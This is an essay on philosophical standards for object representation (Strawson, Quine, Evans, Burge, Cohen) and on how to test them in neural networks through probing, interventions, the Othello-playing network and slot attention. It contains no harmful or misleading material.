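This is a good argument about a scheme of thought like ours, but it is weaker when applied to a creature that picks out a cup only while looking at it, because such a creature does not have to track the cup across gaps in observation.

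### Quine on identity and counting

Quine's slogan was "no entity without identity". He imagined a white cat that faces a dog and bristles. It isn't enough to report that the scene contains white, cat and bristling, because a white dog facing a bristling cat would fit the report too. Logical notation makes the difference plain, with ∃x read as "there is something, x, such that":

- ∃x White(x) ∧ ∃x Cat(x) ∧ ∃x Bristling(x)
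- ∃x (White(x) ∧ Cat(x) ∧ Bristling(x))

The first formula can be true even if a different thing satisfies each part, but the second requires one thing that is white, a cat and bristling. In a passage that Clark quotes, Quine says that at this point "an object has been posited, a cat".

Counting also requires identity. "There are at least two cups" becomes ∃x∃y (Cup(x) ∧ Cup(y) ∧ x ≠ y). Without the last clause, the formula would be true in a room with only one cup, because x and y could both be that cup.

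Quine thought that this took language, because simpler responses leave open what someone is responding to. A child who says "apple" whenever an apple is in view might be responding to the whole apple, to some apple stuff, or to a brief stage in the apple's history, since all of these are present whenever the apple is. She begins to single out whole apples when she masters "that apple", "another apple" and "the same apple". A review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the relevant parts of language as plurals, identity, negation, pronouns and quantifiers (words like "some" and "every"). Quine thought that even then, someone could interpret the child as talking about stages by reinterpreting her word "same" to mean "belongs to the same series of stages".

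The apparatus may not have to be verbal. A bird that hides two nuts, eats one and flies back for the other seems to act on the difference between one nut and another. Quine could reply that the bird only places a feature, "nut there", at a second spot. To rule that out, an experimenter would need a case in which the nuts move.

### Evans on recombining thoughts, and on "warm now"

Evans's best-known requirement, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that a is F must be able to think that a is G, for every property G she has a conception of, and that b is F, for every thing b she can think about. So a person who can think that the cup is chipped and the jug is full can also think that the cup is full and the jug is chipped. If she can think about ten things and twenty properties, she can think 200 such thoughts, apart from any that make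 no sense, such as that a number is chipped.

Evans's reason is that thinking that a cup is chipped takes two abilities, thinking of the cup and thinking of something as chipped, and each can be used in other thoughts. A system with one undivided signal for "chipped cup" and another for "full jug" could respond correctly to both without having either ability.

Evans meant this as a condition on thought. He accepted that the senses deliver information before a creature has concepts for it, but held that this information amounts to perceptual experience only when it feeds a system that thinks and reasons. He also required a thinker to know which thing she is thinking of. Someone who overhears a conversation about a woman called Anna can ask "Who is Anna?" and so refer to her. But Evans doubted that overhearing the conversation was enough to give that person beliefs about Anna in particular.

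In "Things Without the Mind" (1980), Evans considered remarks such as "warm now". We could take someone who says this from time to time to be reporting her own changing state or describing a changing world. If she feels warm whenever it is warm around her, both readings fit her remarks equally well. Evans thought that to describe the world, she would need to distinguish "that of which there is an experience" from "the experience of it", as quoted by Adams and Maher in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. She would be using this distinction if she walked away from a stove, stopped feeling warm, and still thought it was warm beside the stove. For Evans, this requires a rudimentary theory of perception. She has to understand that she felt the warmth because it was there and because she was in the right place to feel it.

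### Burge on constancy

Burge thinks perception requires none of this. He separates it from sensory registration, in which a state merely responds to events at or in the body, as shivering responds to a fall in body temperature. Perception presents something beyond the body and can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge thinks constancy distinguishes perception from registration.

Perception has to solve what Burge calls the underdetermination problem: the light reaching the eye is compatible with many causes. A table one metre wide seen from two metres away fills the same angle of view as one two metres wide seen from four. A square table seen from a chair casts an image with unequal sides, and a table with unequal sides could cast the same image. If someone walks round the square table, the images on her retina keep changing, just as they might if she stood still and the table changed shape.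 Yet she sees one table whose shape stays the same.

On Burge's account, the visual system solves the problem through processes that conform to what he calls formation principles. These processes turn the ambiguous input into a representation of just one of its possible causes, usually one that is common in the creature's surroundings. Few tables change shape as people walk round them, so the visual system represents a square table rather than one that is changing shape. The perceiver doesn't know or apply the principles, and the visual system doesn't represent them, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. The principles also explain mistakes. An Ames room has slanting walls but looks rectangular from one spot, and a person who crosses it seems to grow, because the process favours rectangular rooms.

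Researchers once called certain cells in the frog's retina "bug detectors" because they respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots. Later experiments found that frogs usually ignore a small spot cast by a large, distant thing, but respond to a large spot cast by a small, nearby one. The frog's feeding response therefore depends largely on a thing's actual size rather than the size of its image.

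For Burge, a perceptual state has two parts. One singles out a particular, such as this table, and the other attributes a property to it, such as being square. Coliva (2012) explains in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity* that either part can fail. If the table is slightly lopsided, the state singles out the table but attributes the wrong shape. If the perceiver is hallucinating, the state may single out nothing. Neither part is a concept, because a concept can occur in a general thought such as "cats are mammals", whereas perception attributes properties only to things in the present scene.

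The part that singles something out is controversial. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, imagines a frog that sees a fly called Fred, and asks whether the content of its state would change if someone secretly replaced Fred with an identical-looking fly. Burge holds that the state is about Fred. Schwarz objects that Burge merely stipulates this, and that a state representing only that some fly is passing might explain the frog's behavior just as well. As with the duplicate cups, nothing inside the frog need differ when Fred is replaced, so how the frog treats two flies at once would be better evidence of whether it singles one out.

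Constancy for a feature also falls short of representing an object. A network might report a shirt as white at noon and under a lamp without treating the shirt as a thing. Burge sets a further condition for representing bodies as such. According to Coliva, the perceiver must discriminate three-dimensional figures from their background, represent them as cohesive and bounded, and be able to track them over time, though not necessarily when they move or pass behind something. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that vision often meets this condition on Burge's own account, because the properties he lets vision attribute are mostly ones like colour, shape and texture. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed that grasping objects begins where perception ends. Burge answers with cases in which vision alone picks out objects, but such cases might still be rare.

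Burge's conjecture that perception always needs constancy is harder to accept. It leads him to deny that most smell is perception, including the smell by which a salmon finds its home stream. The reviewer replies that a salmon extracts a stable odour from a changing mixture and treats it as the sign of a distant place, which looks like perception by his own definition. Schwarz adds that a sense of temperature can presumably be wrong about how warm something is, with or without constancy. So constancy is better treated as evidence that a state represents something than as a requirement for it to do so.

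### Do the others ask for too much?

Burge argues that Strawson, Quine and Evans overintellectualise perception. If perceiving a body required a grasp of general principles about when bodies are the same, infants and most animals would not perceive bodies. Vision scientists explain what these infants and animals see without assuming that they grasp such principles. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the criticism devastating as a whole, but finds many of Burge's readings uncharitable.

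Strawson, Quine and Evans could best answer Burge by saying that they were mostly writing about speech and thought. As the reviewer observes, Burge criticizes them for neglecting perception and then reads their arguments as bad theories of it. Strawson could add that he required only a being that "has a use for" the distinction between itself and other things, which need not mean that it can think about the distinction. Quine credited animals with an innate sense of similarity and attributed it to natural selection, so he never thought that sorting things began with grammar.

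Burge has a good reply to Quine's worry about apples and stages of apples. Zoologists explain animals' behaviour by reference to the things that matter to their needs, such as prey and predators, and this favours some interpretations over others. But the reply is hard to apply to networks, because an image classifier doesn't eat or flee. The closest thing it has to a need is the objective people chose for its training, and it might do equally well on that objective whether it responds to cups or to patches of cup-like surface.

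### Can constancy supply correctness?

Adams and Maher draw a deeper objection from the philosopher John Haugeland, who distinguished recognising a thing from merely responding to it. Recognition is of something definite and can be wrong, whereas a mere response cannot be wrong, and one can describe it as a response to many different things. Adams and Maher argue that a constancy mechanism is still only a response, though a complicated one.

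They point out that shivering can go wrong too, since an animal may shiver when its temperature hasn't fallen. If Burge doesn't count this as misrepresentation, they ask, why should he count a similar failure that concerns something further away? Burge says that constancy separates how things appear from how they are. They object that the image on the retina is a real thing with its own shape, not an appearance, so a mechanism that separates it from the table only distinguishes two real things. They also deny that representation depends on variation in the image, because a sphere casts a round image from every side, and it would be odd if we represented cubes but not spheres.

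The example of the sphere does little to weaken Burge's view. A ball's image still grows as the ball approaches, and constancy is a capacity, so it depends on how the mechanism would respond if the input varied. Burge can also explain why the distant cause matters. A scientist can explain shivering by its nearby cause without mentioning accuracy. But the many images of a square table share no single outline, so the scientist has to mention the table's shape to explain why they all lead to the same state, and misperception to explain why an oddly shaped table sometimes leads to that state too.

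But then Burge's test relies partly on explanation, not on constancy alone. A camera with automatic white balance records a shirt as roughly the same white in sunlight and lamplight, but few people would say that it perceives the shirt. Burge can't appeal to biological function either, because he insists that being accurate is different from fulfilling a function. An animal that often mistakes shadows for predators may survive better than a more accurate one. And if a shiver isn't inaccurate when it fails to warm the body, then failing at a function can't be what makes vision inaccurate.

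The other half of the objection is that constancy mechanisms make regular errors that they can't correct. For example, judgements of size often lean towards the size of the image, and the mechanism can do nothing about this. Adams and Maher compare a window that ought to be shut with a person who thinks he ought to shut his mouth. Someone else has to shut the window, but the person can act on the norm himself. They call a system originally beholden to a norm if it can change its own behaviour in response to failing the norm, and derivatively beholden if something else has to make the change. They argue that genuine representation needs the original kind, so a system must be able to correct some of its errors, though not all. They suggest that vervet monkeys may qualify, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

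Burge's reply is that norms of accuracy belong to perception by its nature and that, as Coliva puts his view, the individual need not represent or appreciate them. This fits illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, whose lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The look is inaccurate even though it can't be corrected. Adams and Maher can answer that the person corrected herself even though her vision didn't, and they allow that a constancy mechanism may represent things as part of a larger system. Burge counts perceptual states as states of the whole animal. His reply shows that a state can be wrong without being correctable, but it doesn't explain why constancy should come with a norm of accuracy when, on his view, the workings of a thermostat do not.

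The disagreement affects what to look for in a network. Training corrects a network from outside, and afterwards its connections usually stay fixed. A video model might still correct itself, for example by classifying a dim shape as a cup and then reclassifying it as a bowl when the next frame arrives. Burge would consider this ability useful but not necessary for representation, whereas Adams and Maher would consider it a first step toward what they require.

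### Are the bearers of features places or objects?

For a vision transformer, which works on patches, the simplest thing to attribute features to is a place. Clark thinks that animal senses work in this way. His argument starts from the same puzzle as the red square and the blue circle. From "something is matte" and "something is red" it does not follow that something is both. The inference needs a third premise:

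1. a is matte.
2. b is red.
3. a = b.
4. Therefore something is both matte and red.

Clark takes a and b to be regions of space at a time. He borrows Strawson's term and calls this kind of sensing feature-placing. The regions can't be more features on the list, for the same reason that detectors for "top" and "bottom" didn't help with the square and the triangle.

Clark uses another of Strawson's ideas to explain how the roles of places and features differ. Features exclude one another at a place, so a spot that is red all over isn't green, but several places can have the same feature. One could test a network for this asymmetry by checking whether evidence for green in one patch counts against red in that patch but not against red in the next.

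Cohen (2004), in *Objects, Places, and Perception*, agrees that features need bearers but denies that the bearers are usually places. He imagines a fine red mist and a grainy green mist that drift into the same region. If we could still see that the red one is fine and the green one grainy, there would be two bearers in one place. Blaser and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, in which they superimposed two striped patches on a screen and gradually changed the colour, orientation and stripe width of each. Viewers could follow each patch through these changes, even though both stayed in the same place.

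A defender of Clark might say that the two patches occupy different, very small regions. Cohen answers that stripe width often can't be defined for regions that small. Apparent depth doesn't seem to separate the patches either. In a similar experiment, viewers said the display looked flat, and they did no better when the experimenters added a visible difference in depth.

The objection Cohen finds most compelling is about language. If "that", said while pointing, refers to a place, then a man who says "That is my wife and I love her" declares his love for a place. Clark reads "This is a hand" as meaning that a hand occupies the place, but he doesn't read "This is red" the same way, and Cohen considers the difference ad hoc. The objection is a problem for Clark's account of speech, but it matters less for frogs or image models, which could attribute features to places without having words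 for them.

Cohen himself thinks the bearers of features are mostly visual objects, meaning whatever the visual system can select and follow as it moves, an idea he takes from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. But he concedes that regions probably bear features at an early stage of vision, because to find an edge, vision has to register different brightness in neighbouring regions before it has separated any object from the background. Burnston and Cohen, in *Perception of Features and Perception of Objects*, argue more generally that neither features nor objects always come first. By objects they mean "thin" objects, which are bounded, connected things that trace continuous paths. A thin object can persist without staying the same kind of thing, as might happen if a scarf seemed to turn into a dove in full view.

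Both accounts predict that a network will match features correctly in a photograph of solid, well-separated things, so success on such pictures doesn't show which account is right. A photograph of a shop window is more informative, because a single patch may contain both a vase and the reflection of a car. If the network attributes features only to the patch, it can't register whether the vase or the car is red. When a cup moves from one patch to another in a video, a network that only places features would register cup-like features in the first patch and then in the second, but not that one cup had moved. Cohen notes that Strawson thought we could in principle describe such cases in terms of places alone, but that describing them in terms of ordinary things is enormously simpler.

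### Matching the standard to the purpose

The table compares what each standard requires. The entries on use and error are partly interpretive, because most of these philosophers say more about whether a state can be wrong than about whether a system uses it.

| Standard | Use and error | Binding | Sameness over view and time | Conceptual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, conceptualist reading | Yes, in judgements | Yes | Yes, through change | Yes |
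| Kant, nonconceptualist reading | Disputed | Yes, to a located particular | No | No |
| Strawson | Yes, in statements | Yes | Yes, including after gaps | Yes |
| Quine | Yes, in sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a language |
| Evans, for thought | Yes | Yes | Enough to know which thing it is | Yes, with free recombination |
| Burge, for perception | Yes | At least one property to one particular | Over views only | No |
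| Burge, for bodies as such | Yes | Yes | Yes, while in view | No |
| Adams and Maher | Yes, with a capacity for correction | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Cohen | Yes | Yes, to an object | Yes, while the object moves | No |
| Clark | Yes | Yes, to a place | No | No |

Clark's standard is enough for a model that maps flooded land from satellite images, because its users want to know where the water is and don't need the model to distinguish one lake from another. Burge's standard for perception better suits a robot arm that picks up cups, since the arm has to respond to the size of the cup rather than the size of its image. A car that must follow one pedestrian among several needs to meet Burge's standard for bodies, or Cohen's. Burge's standards are also the fairest for comparing networks with animals, because they don't exclude a creature for lacking language.

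Strawson's standard fits a warehouse robot that has to identify whether the parcel on the shelf is the one it put there yesterday. Quine's fits a language model that processes medical records, where two entries may be about the same patient or different ones. Evans's suits tests of whether a model can apply what it has learned to new combinations.

The nonconceptualist reading of Kant suits someone who wants to know only whether a model has states about particular things, regardless of what it can conclude about them. Anyone who claims that a model understands what an object is, or makes judgements about it, should expect to be held to the conceptualist reading. The capacity for correction that Adams and Maher require matters most for a system that runs unsupervised, because nobody else will notice its mistakes.

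## Testing whether the network uses the state and can get it wrong

Suppose a company builds a robot lawnmower that is meant to stop for snakes. Its camera feeds an image network, whose output makes the mower drive on or stop. An engineer finds a pattern of activations that is strong whenever a snake is in view, but sometimes also when the camera sees a coil of rope. The correlations would be the same whether the pattern represents snakes and is occasionally wrong, or responds to snakes and ropes alike and is never wrong.

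### Snakes and ropes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If a state stands for whatever causes it, and both snakes and ropes cause it, then it stands for snakes-or-ropes, and a rope can't set it off by mistake. Anything else that seems to set it off by mistake also becomes part of what it stands for. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that causes also come in chains. Light reflected from the snake reaches the camera and forms an image on its sensor, and the state correlates with the light and the image as well as with the snake.

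Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't show whether the state is wrong. For Dretske, a state carries the information that a snake is present only if a snake is present, so, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes, information in his sense rules out misrepresentation. Statistical measures allow an imperfect correlation, but they don't identify errors either. Baker and colleagues compare a person with normal sight and a person who has just put on prism glasses that flip the image. The second person reaches left for things on her right, although her visual states carry as much information about the scene as the first person's.

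### Function as the answer

The most influential reply is that a state stands for what it is *supposed* to respond to, given its function. Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed such theories in the 1980s. In Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Millikan puts more weight on whatever uses the state, and on the conditions under which using it has helped. Suppose an animal's alarm state evolved because it made the animal's ancestors jump away from snakes. Jumping away from sticks and vines didn't help them, so the state stands for snakes, and it misrepresents a rope that triggers it.

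Burge denies that accuracy is a matter of function, but many philosophers are more troubled by a different objection, Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content comes from history, nothing in his head stands for anything, although he would jump away from a snake exactly as the original person would.

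The same problem could arise for a network. Suppose someone sets a network's connection strengths at random and, by coincidence, they exactly match those in the mower's network. The two networks would respond identically to every photograph, and no experiment on their activations could distinguish them. Yet the historical theory implies that only one of them represents snakes.

Nicholas Shea accepts part of this. According to Landau and Keren, he grants that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that Swampman acquires it by interacting with his surroundings, learning from feedback and settling into behaviour that works. So learning and design, as well as evolution, can supply functions. This leaves room for trained networks to represent things, but gives no reason to think that the accidental copy of the mower's network does so if its connections stay fixed.

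In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) object that a system's history lies outside the system and so can't have a causal role in it. They require that the system itself be able, in principle, to discover its error, as a person does when the "snake" turns out to be a rope. By this standard, a network that simply maps images to labels never misrepresents. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, then from its own perspective it has correctly detected wrinkles. They contrast this with a small simulated network that has units for "salt", "tasting" and "salty". If "salt" and "tasting" are active but "salty" is not, an error unit activates and suppresses "salt".

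History doesn't act on the mower now, but it does explain why this state is connected to the brakes. Self-correction also seems too strong a condition on error. If the company trained the mower to stop for snakes and drive past ropes, then stopping for a rope is a mistake whether or not the mower can detect it. Self-correction is still worth testing for as a further ability, for the reasons Adams and Maher give.

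### What training can supply

Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps connections because of their past effects on the output. It is also much easier to inspect, since engineers write down the objective, while biologists have to reconstruct what selection favoured. But Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt acquires a new function. She avoids these questions by specifying a task and asking what a state represents relative to it.

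Training can't make a state represent one thing rather than another if the training examples don't distinguish them. If the mower's training included ropes and penalised it for stopping for them, we have a principled reason to call such a stop an error. If no ropes appeared, training would have favoured a detector of long, curved things just as much as a detector of snakes, and it may be indeterminate which of these the state represents. The frog that snaps at dots on a screen raises the same question about natural selection, but an engineer can at least inspect the network's training set.

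### Two sets of conditions, and where they conflict

Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. She also describes how to test each condition.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property. If Z is the property and h the activations, the amount of information is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), the same measure as for binding. A probe's expected loss on new inputs, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(Z|h). For example, if half the pictures contain snakes, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a picture contains a snake.

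To test whether the network uses the state, the experimenter makes the activations less informative about the property while leaving other information roughly unchanged. If the network uses the state, its output should get worse in the way expected from losing that information. Harding takes an example from a referee, in which a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing information about number should move the split towards 50–50. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its performance may have dropped, but it still gets the number right, so the experimenter has probably disturbed something else.

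To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts with a mistake the model makes. Suppose the model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and she suspects that one of its states wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb. If she is right, changing only that state to the value for a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He doesn't claim that these conditions are necessary. Unlike Harding, he doesn't tie representation to a task. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in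 the city to any other, and he thinks a representation should likewise explain behaviour across tasks. He is right that we want explanations that hold across tasks, but each experiment still uses a particular task. The natural compromise is to run Harding's tests on several tasks and see whether the same content fits them all.

They disagree more deeply about misrepresentation. Yetman rejects the condition because a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether using it succeeds. A driver who stays on the highways does well with a map that is wrong about every other street, and someone who consistently misreads an accurate map gets lost. These examples show that a bad outcome doesn't prove that the state is wrong. But Harding's condition requires only that the state *could* be wrong, and the highway driver's map is wrong about the side streets even if he never notices.

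Dropping the condition also brings back the disjunction problem. The mower's state carries information about snakes-or-ropes, the network can use that information, and the state helps cause stops for both snakes and ropes. Yetman says he leaves aside how a state gets its content, so this is more a gap in his account than an error. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein call Harding's condition redundant for their purposes, but they are concerned with beliefs, which can be false anyway.

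Williams and colleagues separate the search for vehicles (the internal states that represent something) from the search for their contents (what those states represent). Harding treats the vehicle as the whole range of activations a component has across inputs, because a single activation can't be interpreted by itself. She adds that one vehicle can have several contents, so her interventions must leave other information in place. Williams and colleagues point out that a theory of content need not start from information. On other theories, a state represents a domain because its structure matches the domain's, as the layout of a map matches the layout of streets.

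### The procedure, with invented numbers

The engineer collects photographs of 200 kinds of things, half of them kinds of snake. She trains a large probe to tell snakes from everything else, and it is right on 95% of new photographs.

She then runs a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed for language models in 2019. She tosses a coin for each kind of thing and labels every photograph of that kind with the result, "heads" or "tails". Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each kind and memorising its label. A second probe of the same design gets 85% on new photographs of these kinds. The difference between the two probes' scores, called selectivity, is only 10 points, so the first probe may also have relied heavily on memorising. The engineer tries again with a small linear probe.

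| Probe (invented figures) | Snake or not | Heads or tails | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Small, linear | 91% | 55% | 36 points |

The small probe is less accurate but gives better evidence, because it can barely memorise the arbitrary labels. But selectivity is a property of the probe, so a selectivity of 36 points doesn't show that the network uses the state.

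To find out, she lowers the state to its usual level for empty grass while the network sees photographs of snakes. The mower then stops only 12% of the time, down from 96%, but it still stops for children 98% of the time. When she raises the state to its usual level for snakes on photographs of empty grass, the mower stops. She also moves the activations equally far in random directions. This has little effect, so the first result doesn't just show that the network is fragile.

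Last, she looks for natural errors. She finds 40 ordinary photographs in which the mower stopped for a rope. The snake state is strong in 30 of these. When she lowers it to the correct level, the mower drives on in 27. In those 27 cases, the state was wrong and the mower stopped because of it. In the 10 photographs where the state was weak, the mistake must have come from somewhere else.

When the engineer raises the state on a picture of empty grass, she makes it wrong herself and learns how later layers respond. The ropes add a case in which the network's own processing produced the wrong value. Calling that value wrong still relies on the fact that training penalised stops for ropes.

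### How the procedure can mislead

*The probe may do the computing.* A powerful probe could compute the information itself, even from the output of the retina. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, Belinkov warns that what follows from a successful probe is "less obvious" than researchers often assume. Simple probes reduce this risk, but they can miss information that is there. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow any clues a child can, but may also follow clues the child can't. A small probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

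*The intervention may push activations outside their normal range.* Harding notes that later layers may then behave strangely, and that the effect may grow with each layer. In an experiment Yetman describes, researchers found a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks patterns like this appear to meet all four of his conditions. The experiment shows that the pattern influences the model's output. But a state that represents a bridge should affect what the model concludes about the bridge, and claiming to be the bridge is a strange conclusion, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the pattern represents.

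One remedy is to make the smallest change that alters the probe's reading. Another is to copy in activations from a real input, though Harding warns that this assumes the copied state was right about its own input. The opposite mistake is also possible, because if two parts of a network do the same job, disabling one may change nothing even though both normally contribute.

*Several contents may fit equally well.* Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model. The probes did well at first, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, for some probes to below chance. The probes had apparently found something that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences. The engineer could similarly test the mower on stretched-out snakes and coiled ropes to see whether the state tracks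 snakes or curved shapes.

If two properties always occur together in training, such tests may not show which one the state represents, and Harding accepts that this can then be indeterminate. The problem is worse in large models, because the number of possible chance correlations between activations and a property grows with the size of the model, according to a proof that Landau and Keren cite.

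### The network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips the trapped discs, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one. Li and colleagues trained their Othello network, mentioned earlier, on millions of transcripts, each a bare list of moves such as A4, E6, B3. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board.

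According to Yetman, at its best the network's predicted moves were legal 99.99% of the time. To check whether it had memorised sequences, Li and colleagues retrained it on transcripts with a quarter of the possible games removed. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on the full range of games, so it is very unlikely to be using a stored table of positions and replies. But choosing legal moves doesn't by itself show how the network chooses them. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who drives to her children's school by an unfamiliar route. She may have a map, or she may just prefer right turns and live in a town where right turns lead to the school.

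Li and colleagues trained probes on the network's internal activations to read whether each square was black, white or empty, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each square "mine" if it held a disc belonging to the player about to move, "yours" if it held the opponent's, and "empty" otherwise. With these labels, linear probes worked. The information was already in a simple format, but the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The result also suggests that, if these states have a content, it is closer to "a disc of the player to move" than to "a black disc", although anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other.

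Nanda and colleagues then changed the activations at every layer so that one square's reading switched from "yours" to "mine", or the reverse. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is much more specific than a drop in performance, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves become legal or illegal when one disc changes colour.

They also found that, as a game goes on, the network often computes its next move before it has computed the board. Yetman suggests this is because nearly every empty square is a legal move late in the game, so the network can do well without using the positions of the discs. Even a network that represents the board state therefore doesn't use it for every prediction.

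Yetman (2025) concludes that the board states meet all his conditions and that we can be very confident the network's play depends partly on representations. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* is more cautious about inferring representation from a mapping. But the interventions show that the network uses these states in the way their supposed content predicts. Without that evidence, we would have only the probes, and the review's caution would be decisive.

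The evidence that the states can be wrong is good but less complete. Training rewarded the network for predicting moves in real games, and which moves are legal depends on what is on the squares, so there is a principled reason to think the states are about the squares. When an experimenter flips the reading for a square, the state is wrong about the game in progress, and the network predicts moves that fit the altered board. Natural errors would be better evidence, and researchers could look for them in the roughly one in ten thousand predictions that are illegal. If the network had a square wrong in those positions, and correcting it made the prediction legal, the states would pass Harding's test for misrepresentation without a researcher having introduced the error, but Yetman describes no test of this kind.

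It is still reasonable to say that the network passes, and that its board states are representations by the definition adopted at the start.

But they represent features at places, not discs. Each of the states found so far concerns a square, and its possible values are "mine", "yours" and "empty". If the reading for D3 changes from "yours" to "mine", someone may have turned over the disc on D3 or replaced it with another disc showing the other colour. People could play Othello the second way, with separate black and white discs, and the transcripts would be identical. So nothing in the training could have rewarded the network for distinguishing one disc that changes colour from two discs that succeed each other. Its representation is close to Strawson's feature-placing, with the 64 squares as the places.

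In an ordinary game of Othello, a disc never leaves its square, so a state that follows the square also follows the disc. That is because of how people play, not because of anything the network does. The mower's camera would likewise follow a particular rope if the rope never moved and nobody replaced it. Chess would be a better test, because pieces move and the rules sometimes depend on a piece's past. A player may not castle with a rook that has left its corner and come back, even though the board looks the same as if the rook had never moved. A network could get this right by storing only that castling on that side is no longer allowed, so researchers would have to show that the network ties this information to the rook.

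## Testing whether a vision model assigns features to the right object

Each square on an Othello board holds at most one disc, so the Othello network didn't have to determine which disc a colour belonged to. Objects in photographs aren't separated this neatly, and a vision model has to group the right features together before it can attribute a colour to an object.

### The binding problem in people and in networks

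The psychologist Anne Treisman posed this problem for human vision. In her feature integration theory, the visual system processes colour, shape and position independently, and attention then selects one location at a time and joins the features there. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that without this step, people may experience "illusory conjunctions", such as seeing a red circle and a blue square as a blue circle and a red square.

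People often make these errors when they have to judge a crowded display very quickly, as Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. With more time, someone looking for a green T among green Ls and red Ts can avoid them by attending to one letter at a time, which stops the letters from interfering with each other.

Greff and colleagues applied the binding problem to neural networks. They say that the brain evidently binds features, though we don't fully understand how, whereas networks are limited in their ability to do it. Training fixes a network's connections, which largely determine what information gets combined, but the features that belong together differ from image to image. They divide the problem into segregation (dividing the input into objects), representation (keeping the information about each object separate) and composition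 (using the separate objects to make new inferences). If a model reports a red circle that isn't there, any of the three could have failed.

The simplest way to keep objects separate is to give each its own store, called a slot. Greff and colleagues compare several ways of assigning slots. If each slot belongs to a location, an object that moves may change slots. If each belongs to a category, the network can't represent two cups at once, because there is only one cup slot. The most flexible design lets any slot hold any object, but it needs a way to stop identical slots from all taking the same content.

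### Slot attention, step by step

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) proposed a widely used design of the flexible kind in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. Suppose the input is a picture of a red square and a blue circle.

1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each position, with a code for the position added.
2. The slot module fills each slot with random numbers drawn from the same distribution.
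3. It scores how well each position i matches each slot j: M_ij = k(input_i)·q(slot_j)/√D, where k and q are learned transformations and D is the length of the vectors they produce.
4. It converts the scores at each position into shares with a softmax over the slots: share_ij = e^(M_ij) / Σ_l e^(M_il).
5. For each slot, it averages the information from all positions, weighted by the slot's shares.
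6. A learned function combines this average with the slot's previous contents, and the module returns to step 3. Locatello and colleagues trained it with three rounds.

Step 4 makes the slots compete. If a position inside the red square has a score of 2 for slot A and 0 for slot B, slot A's share is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, and slot B gets the other 12%. Slot A now contains more of the square, so its score there might rise to 4 in the next round, which would give it 98%. Ordinary attention would instead make each slot's weights add up to 1 across positions, so both slots could concentrate on the square and leave out the circle.

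The random start also matters, because two slots with the same starting values would get the same scores and updates in every round and would never separate.

Locatello and colleagues trained one version without any labels. A decoder turned each slot into a partial picture and a mask showing where that picture applied, and training reduced the difference between the combined picture and the original. They compared the masks with the true outlines, using a score that is 0 for random grouping and 100 for a perfect match. On rendered scenes of up to six simple solids, the model scored 98.8, while a comparison model with a plain network in place of slot attention scored 60.4. Slot attention did almost as well on grey versions of the scenes (98.5), so it didn't need colour to separate the solids. It also worked on scenes with more objects than any in its training, once the experimenters gave it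 more slots.

The design guarantees that every position's shares add up to 1, all slots use the same format, and any slot can hold any content. Two cups can therefore occupy two slots. When a later stage reads colour and shape from a single slot, it attributes both to the same thing. But the design doesn't guarantee that this thing is an object. On a dataset of simple block shapes, one of the five training runs divided the images into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left that run out of the average. The model usually spread a uniform background over all the slots. On white shapes against black, it scored only 69.4.

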